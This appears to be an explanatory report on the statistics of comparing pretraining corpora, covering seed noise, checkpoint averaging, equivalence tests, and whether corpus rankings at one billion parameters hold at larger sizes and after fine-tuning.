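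With a fixed budget, training once on each corpus can be the better choice. Suppose a team has the budget for 24 runs, and the true averages of its candidate corpora have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the seed noise. If it trains once on each of 24 corpora, the winner will on average be 1.4 points better than a typical candidate. If it trains three times on each of eight corpora, the winner will on average be only 1.2 points better, because the best of eight corpora is usually not as good as the best of 24. With seed noise of 2 points, training three times on each of eight corpora is slightly better, with an average gain of 0.93 points against 0.87.

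The winner's score still overstates its advantage. In the 24-corpus example, the winner would appear to lead the average by about 2.8 points, twice its real advantage, because the corpus with the highest score usually benefited from luck as well as quality. To report the size of the gain, a team should retrain the winner and its closest rivals with new seeds and leave the original scores out of the estimate.

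Testing many corpora also makes false winners more likely. Among 25 equally good corpora there are 300 pairs, and about 15 of them would show a significant gap at the 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by 300 corrects for this, but raises the number of runs needed to detect a 1-point gap from 16 per corpus to 43. Adding benchmarks also makes false winners more likely. If two equally good corpora are compared on six tests with independent noise, there is a 26% chance that at least one test shows a significant gap.

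### Averaging checkpoints

A cheaper way to reduce noise is to test the last few checkpoints of each run and average their scores. If σ_s is the deviation between seeds and σ_c the deviation between checkpoints, the average of k checkpoints has a standard deviation of about

√(σ_s² + σ_c² / k).

If the standard deviation is 0.8 points both between seeds and between checkpoints of the same run, a single checkpoint's score has a total standard deviation of 1.13 points. Averaging five checkpoints lowers this to 0.88, which reduces the number of runs needed per corpus to detect a 1-point gap from about 20 to 12. Averaging more checkpoints can't reduce the number of runs below 10, because all the checkpoints of a run share its seed.

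Heineman and colleagues used 60-million-parameter models to predict how corpora rank at 1B parameters. They compared single checkpoints with five-checkpoint averages, for both accuracy and bits per byte. The table gives decision accuracy in percent, and each pair of corpora accounts for a third of a percentage point.

| Score | Accuracy, single checkpoint | Accuracy, averaged | Bits per byte, single checkpoint | Bits per byte, averaged |
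|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 94.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 82.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag | 71.1 | 72.3 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| MMLU | 89.1 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 66.8 | 68.3 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 62.2 | 77.3 | 68.6 | 71.3 |

On single tests, averaging reorders at most five of 300 pairs, and it sometimes makes the ranking slightly worse. The 30-task average gains 15 points when scored by accuracy, perhaps partly because of missing scores, but less than 3 when scored by bits per byte.

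Averaging over checkpoints matters more for tests whose scores swing widely. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares the effect of preliminary training at the last checkpoint with its average effect over six checkpoints, for 12 combinations of corpus and model size. For the mean score on ten tests, including ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and LAMBADA, the two estimates always had the same sign and differed by about half a point. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the sign flipped in six of the 12 cases, including one where a gain of 2.9 points at the last checkpoint became an average loss of 0.3.

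Six checkpoints from one training run are repeated measurements of that run, not six experiments. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) correctly treats them this way and counts the run as the unit of replication. The pre-pretraining study uses a looser test, calling a gain stable if it exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints. One of its own 1B control models, trained for 500 extra steps on ordinary text, passes that test with a gain of 3.0 points on SciQ and a standard deviation of 0.9. That gain could easily be seed noise that every checkpoint inherited.

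### Smoothing the curve and adding questions

Heineman and colleagues also smoothed whole training curves with an exponential moving average, which replaces each score with a weighted average of that score and the previous smoothed value. If the scores are 36, 38 and 35 and the two values get equal weight, the smoothed scores are 36, 37 and 36. They then compared the ranking of corpora partway through training with the ranking at the end. Smoothing made the two rankings match better at almost every step, so a team can drop weak corpora earlier and use the compute for other runs. But both rankings came from the same runs, so a corpus with an unlucky seed can rank too low in both.

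Adding questions to a test also helps up to a point. Suppose that retraining a model makes a quarter of its answers independently right or wrong with equal probability, and also shifts its overall score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. More questions average out the randomness in individual answers but not the overall shift.

| Questions | Deviation from coin flips | Total deviation | Runs each for a 1-point gap |
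|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 5 |

The first 500 extra questions reduce the number of runs needed per corpus by ten, while the 8,000 added between the last two rows reduce it by only four. The real benchmarks that Heineman and colleagues sampled behaved similarly, and AutoBencher's signal-to-noise ratio levelled off at around 2,000 questions.

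### Why most teams still train once

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that pretraining comparisons at this scale are rarely repeated with independent seeds, and cites two recent comparisons at one to eight billion parameters that ran each method once. Its own experiments used three seeds for nearly every model. For one method at 1.3 billion parameters, one seed diverged, meaning that training broke down, while the other two converged. A team that had trained only the failed run might have abandoned the method.

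In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) defend the usual practice of running one seed per configuration. Their method lets many copies of a model train together over slow connections. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, which they used instead to tune the learning rate and other settings. A badly tuned competitor is at a disadvantage with every seed, so repeating runs can't correct for it. They also cite a related study of 134-million-parameter models with 16 copies, in which the standard deviation of validation loss over four seeds was at most 0.011.

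By that estimate, some of their results don't need a second seed. With 128 copies, their method's loss is 0.14 lower than that of the best competing decentralised method, about nine times the standard deviation of the gap between two runs. With 16 copies, the lead is 0.02, or 1.3 standard deviations, and could be due to chance. The tuning argument is weaker for comparisons of corpora, because teams usually use the same training settings for every corpus and have less to tune.

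The pre-pretraining study also cites the compute required, since its 3B experiments alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. A better defence is that its result repeats across settings, with preliminary training raising the ten-test average in 11 of the 12 combinations of corpus and size. If preliminary training had no effect, 11 or more gains would occur about once in 300 attempts. The 12 pairs of runs in effect replicate one another, but they support a claim about the method in general, not about any one combination.

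A team comparing two corpora can train on both at several sizes. If one corpus wins at all four sizes tested, luck is a less likely explanation, though if the corpora were equally good, one or the other would still win at all four sizes one time in eight. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence, because all the scores come from the same two models.

Repeated runs can also give inconsistent results. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the same technique in several languages, with three runs per set-up, and the benefit varied unexpectedly widely between identical runs. In some set-ups, preliminary training helped in some runs and hurt in others. The smallest models, with 154 million parameters, did gain consistently in English with most of the artificial languages. The researchers in the other study attribute the steadier gains of their 3B models to large training batches,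 but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

### A tie is not proof of equality

Suppose a team trains three models on each of two corpora, and the average scores differ by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −2.1 to +2.5 points. The gap isn't significant, but either corpus could still be 2 points better. The result shows only that the gap is probably smaller than about 2.5 points.

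To show that two corpora are practically equal, a team needs an equivalence test. Before training, it chooses a margin *m*, the largest gap it would ignore. Afterwards, it checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. If the corpora really are equal, the test needs about 17.1 × (σ / *m*)² runs per corpus to have an 80% chance of passing. When σ and *m* are both 1 point, that is 18 runs per corpus, slightly more than it takes to detect a 1-point gap.

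In the orthogonality study, one version of the constraint it tests lowered the training loss with some seeds and raised it with others. The study reports the largest improvement the data allow, which is 0.0049, 0.0023 and 0.0003 for its three training lengths. This is more useful than just calling the result a tie, because readers can judge whether an improvement of that size would matter.

Cagnasso and colleagues apply a looser standard to ties. They trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about a billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. It scored 52.4% on HellaSwag with their method and 52.6% with a rival method that sends eight times as much data. They call the scores comparable because the gap lies within the error bars of about half a point. Those error bars match the binomial formula for 10,042 questions, so they leave out variation between seeds. If scores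 had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, comparing one run of each method would reliably detect only gaps of about 1.2 points or more. The nearly identical validation losses, 2.368 and 2.367, are better evidence that the method does little harm to the model.

### When a team hopes for a tie

Ties need the most care when they are the result a team wants. Suppose developers filter text about dangerous biology out of a corpus so that their model never learns it. They train one 1B model on the filtered corpus and one on the original, find no significant difference on the usual benchmarks, and conclude that the filter does not reduce general ability.

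According to the table of detectable gaps, this design would usually miss a real loss of less than about 1 point on HellaSwag or cloze MMLU, 2 on ARC-Easy, 3 on LAMBADA and ARC-Challenge, and 4 on OpenBookQA. Moving from Dolma to DCLM changed cloze MMLU by 2.9 points in Ai2's comparison, so the design would detect a loss as large as the effect of changing corpora, but it could easily miss the effect of a slightly stricter filter. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses this kind of design, testing a document filter at one billion parameters with one pair of runs.

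An average over many tests is more sensitive than a single test. In the pre-pretraining study, the average of ten tests had a seed deviation of about 0.25 points at three billion parameters, so one run per dataset can detect a gap of 1 point. But gaining even 1 point takes a lot of training. The study's ordinary 3B model averaged 60.8% after 63 billion tokens and 62.0% after 84 billion, so a filter that lowered the average by 1.2 points would waste about a quarter of the training compute.

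The developers only need to show that the filter does no serious harm. This takes fewer runs than showing full equivalence because they don't have to rule out that the filter helps. They need about 12.4 × (σ / m)² runs on each corpus, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and m is the smallest loss they want to rule out. To rule out a loss of half a point on an average with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, they need four runs on each corpus.

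The choice of tests matters as much as the number of runs. If both models score 26% on letter-format MMLU, they will tie whatever the filter removed, and extra seeds will only confirm that neither can answer by letter. If the filter lowered accuracy on a 300-question biology subject by 10 points, overall MMLU accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points, so the developers should report the subjects closest to the removed text separately. They could also train a control model on a quarter fewer tokens of the original corpus. If the benchmarks can't tell that model from one trained on the full corpus, a tie between the filtered and unfiltered models is very weak evidence about how much the filter hurts performance.

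## Does a ranking found at one billion parameters hold for larger or fine-tuned models?

With enough runs, a team can tell which corpus gives the higher score at one billion parameters. Most teams then want to train a larger model on that corpus and fine-tune it. The ranking of the corpora can change at either step, and running more seeds at one billion parameters can't show whether it will.

### How a ranking can reverse

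A crossover happens when corpus A gives the better model at one size and corpus B gives the better model at a larger size. A common formula for how a model's loss falls with training compute C is

L(C) = K / C^α + E.

E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, K is the part that compute can remove, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. Suppose α is 0.2, C is compute in multiples of a 1B run, corpus A has K = 0.74 and E = 1.26, and corpus B has K = 0.84 and E = 1.20. If every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size.

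| Model size | Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.02 | 2.84 | 2.99 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 49 | 1.60 | 1.59 | −0.01 |
| 70 billion | 4,900 | 1.40 | 1.35 | −0.04 |

A team that trained fifty seeds at one billion parameters would measure A's lead of 0.04 very precisely and still choose the wrong corpus for a 70B model. The lead shrinks between 150 million and one billion parameters, a sign that the ranking may reverse at larger sizes, but the team sees this only if it trains at both sizes.

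Real experiments show such reversals too. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how often to repeat a small dataset during training. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters the loss was 0.139 lower with 24. The best filtering rate also shifted predictably with scale in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which selects documents that resemble benchmark questions.

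### What DataDecide found about crossovers

Magnusson and colleagues found that, on the average of their ten tests, 150-million-parameter models ranked about 80% of corpus pairs in the same order as 1B models. This implies that crossovers are fairly rare, which seems to conflict with their observation that the corpora's trend lines crossed frequently.

Seed noise can explain both. With a true gap of half a point and a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, one run per corpus ranks the better corpus first 64% of the time. If the gap is the same at two model sizes, the winner differs between the two sizes 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 46% of the time, even though no real crossover exists. Corpora that are far apart keep their order, so most of the 300 pairs can still be ranked correctly.

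### Extrapolating with scaling laws

A scaling law could in principle predict a crossover, because it gives each corpus its own curve. Magnusson and colleagues trained several small models on each corpus and fitted the loss formula above to the models' final losses. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy, extended both curves to one billion parameters, and ranked the corpora by predicted accuracy.

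None of the eight versions of this method that were tested made better decisions than ranking the corpora at one size with the same compute. Part of the reason is that the compute budget for a fit has to cover every model used in it. The predictions also missed the true 1B accuracy by 3.1 points on average for the standard version and 2.6 for the most accurate one. These errors are larger than many of the gaps between corpora, although an error that affected every corpus equally would not change their order.

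One version of the scaling law did far worse, with an average error of 65 points. It estimates the effects of parameters and training tokens separately, but every DataDecide model is trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the two always rise together and the fit probably couldn't separate their effects. A suite that trains each model size on several token counts might test scaling laws more fairly.

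All of this evidence stops at one billion parameters.

Heineman and colleagues extrapolated further, from small models to one of 13 billion parameters. The predicted accuracy was off by 1.4% of the true score on HellaSwag, 4.3% on MMLU and 9.7% on ARC-Challenge. These models all trained on the same data mixture, so the experiment doesn't test whether extrapolation ranks corpora correctly.

### Corpora compared at one billion parameters and above

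The most direct test is still the comparison of ten curation methods by Li and colleagues. The correlations they report between model sizes are Pearson's, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so they don't directly count how often the order held. The earlier formula, ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π, gives an estimate:

| Smaller model | Correlation with 6.9B | Estimated pairs in the same order, of 45 |
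|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 0.838 | 37 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.956 | 41 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.982 | 42 |

With only ten methods, a correlation of 0.956 is compatible with a true value from about 0.82 to 0.99, which corresponds to between 36 and 43 of the 45 pairs of methods keeping their order. A few very poor methods would also raise the correlation, even if the good ones changed order.

Results for fine-tuning data are similar. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranks seven recipes for selecting fine-tuning examples, using models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top two recipes swapped places, but choosing the 1.5B winner for the 7B model would lower its score by only 0.02 points. The third-best recipe at 1.5B finished 2.7 points behind the winner at 7B.

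*FLUX* (2026) compares a new web corpus, FLUX, with FineWeb and DCLM at 530 million, one billion and three billion parameters. On the average of nine tests, FLUX ranks first, DCLM second and FineWeb last at both 530 million and one billion, and FLUX also leads at three billion. Individual tests are less consistent. Comparing each pair of corpora on each test gives 27 comparisons, and four of them reverse between 530 million and one billion parameters. On ARC-Easy, for example, FLUX leads DCLM by 2.1 points at the smaller size and trails by 1.5 at the larger. With gaps this small, seed noise could account for most of the reversals. The makers of FLUX ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

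*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj et al., 2025) trained models of four sizes on nine corpora, using 300 billion tokens each, and ranked the corpora by average score over eleven tests. For the eight corpora with results at every size, the rankings at 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters had a rank correlation of 0.976, because one neighbouring pair swapped places. Between 130 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.738.

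Much of that change came from MixtureVitae, a corpus with a large share of maths, code, reasoning and instruction text. It ranked eighth at 130 million parameters, seventh at 400 million, fifth at 1.3 billion and fourth at 1.7 billion. The crossover looks real because the corpus climbs at every step. At 1.7 billion parameters, MixtureVitae nearly matches FineWeb-Edu on the average, but only because it scores 39% to FineWeb-Edu's 26% on MMLU and 49% to 21% on CommonsenseQA. FineWeb-Edu leads by 64% to 59% on the other nine tests. Without CommonsenseQA, MixtureVitae drops from fourth place to seventh.

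Nemotron-CC-HQ had its largest leads on the same two tests, probably also because instruction-like text teaches models to answer by letter. The increase with model size suggests that a model must also be large enough to learn this. Models trained on other corpora might learn the same skill with more parameters or more training, and MixtureVitae's advantage would then shrink again.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how well a ranking from small models transfers. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), rankings from models of roughly 70 to 125 million parameters trained at ordinary learning rates had a rank correlation below 0.75 with those from larger models. Lower learning rates improved the agreement on nearly every measure. However, *Domain2Vec* (2025) found that the ranking of mixtures of two corpora, C4 and Knowledge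 Pile, hardly changed between 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. It ranked the mixtures by loss on a fixed set of texts, which is less noisy than benchmark accuracy, and the best mixture varied a great deal from one set of texts to another.

### A useful benchmark at one size may be useless at another

Heineman and colleagues calculated signal-to-noise ratios for OLMo 2 models of four sizes. They estimated the noise from the last 30 checkpoints of each OLMo 2 run and the signal from open models trained with a similar amount of compute.

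| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 14.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

HellaSwag becomes less useful for comparing larger models because strong models all do well on it. The gap between the best and worst models falls from 18% of the average score at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.8% at 32 billion, while the noise only falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. Minerva MATH 500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, becomes more useful as models grow. At 1.5 billion parameters, models solve so few problems that the score swings by 54% of its own value between checkpoints, compared with 9% at 32 billion.

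MMLU's ratio drops to 3.4 at 7B, probably because the 7B run seems to have had one outlying checkpoint. With the noise measured at 13B, the ratio would be about 13.

A team that picks a corpus at 1B therefore can't see differences in mathematical skill that may matter most in a larger model. MMLU in its usual letter format has the same problem. Most 1B models score near chance on it, but at 7 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% when Li and colleagues varied the details of their quality filter.

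The table doesn't show how well these tests separate *corpora* at larger sizes, because each signal comes from at least eight open models per size that differ in more than their data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) predicted the scores of 92 open models, first from size and training tokens alone, then with details of architecture and data added. Adding these details cut the average error on every test, by 3% to 28%. The largest cut was on LAMBADA, where the error fell from 9.5 points to 6.9. The study doesn't separate the effects of data and architecture.

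Small groups also make low ratios hard to interpret. Eight models that differ only by noise would have a ratio of about 2.8, so the ratios of 2.1 and 2.4 for OpenBookQA and 2.3 for ARC-Challenge are no evidence that those tests separate the models.

### Which rankings survive fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the corpus that ranks first before this step still ranks first afterwards. They trained models of 240 million and one billion parameters on nine data mixtures. The web text in each mixture came from RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM and made up 65%, 45% or 25% of the total. The rest was code and reference works. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction dataset, Tulu-v2-mix.

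For each of 20 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before fine-tuning and the nine after it. A correlation near 1 means the mixtures kept their relative positions.

| Benchmark | 240 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BoolQ | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.32 | 0.77 |
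| WinoGrande | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| WiC (word meanings in context) | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Mean of 20 benchmarks | 0.49 | 0.59 |

HellaSwag is the best predictor by a wide margin, and ARC-Easy is a good one at one billion parameters. OpenBookQA, MultiRC and WiC are poor predictors at both sizes. The study doesn't include MMLU or LAMBADA.

Fan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reorganises how models handle tasks such as WiC. Noise could also explain the low correlations. If the true order of the mixtures stayed the same but noise made up half the variation in scores at each stage, the measured correlation would be only 0.5. OpenBookQA has 500 questions and WiC 638, so both are prone to noise. With nine mixtures, OpenBookQA's 0.33 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, and the true correlation for WiC, measured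 at −0.43, could easily be zero.

HellaSwag's 0.99 is too high to be chance, but it may partly reflect how different the mixtures are. Knowledge of everyday scenes helps on HellaSwag, and a mixture with 65% web text contains far more such scenes than one with 25%. The order of two similar web corpora might hold less reliably.

In the same study, one ranking may reverse with model size. At 240 million parameters, models trained on the FineWeb-Edu mixtures beat those trained on the RefinedWeb mixtures by 5.0 points on four tests of whether one sentence follows from another. At one billion parameters, they trailed by 4.4 points. The reversal was smaller after fine-tuning but still present. On the four science tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 2.1 points at the smaller size and 2.5 at the larger.

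The reversal is weaker evidence than the 9.4-point swing suggests. One of the four tests has only 56 questions and another has 277, and a model that can't yet do such a test may favour one label, which can move its score by many points. The steady science result fits better with the other comparisons of FineWeb-Edu, which found the same advantage on ARC across several sizes and training set-ups.
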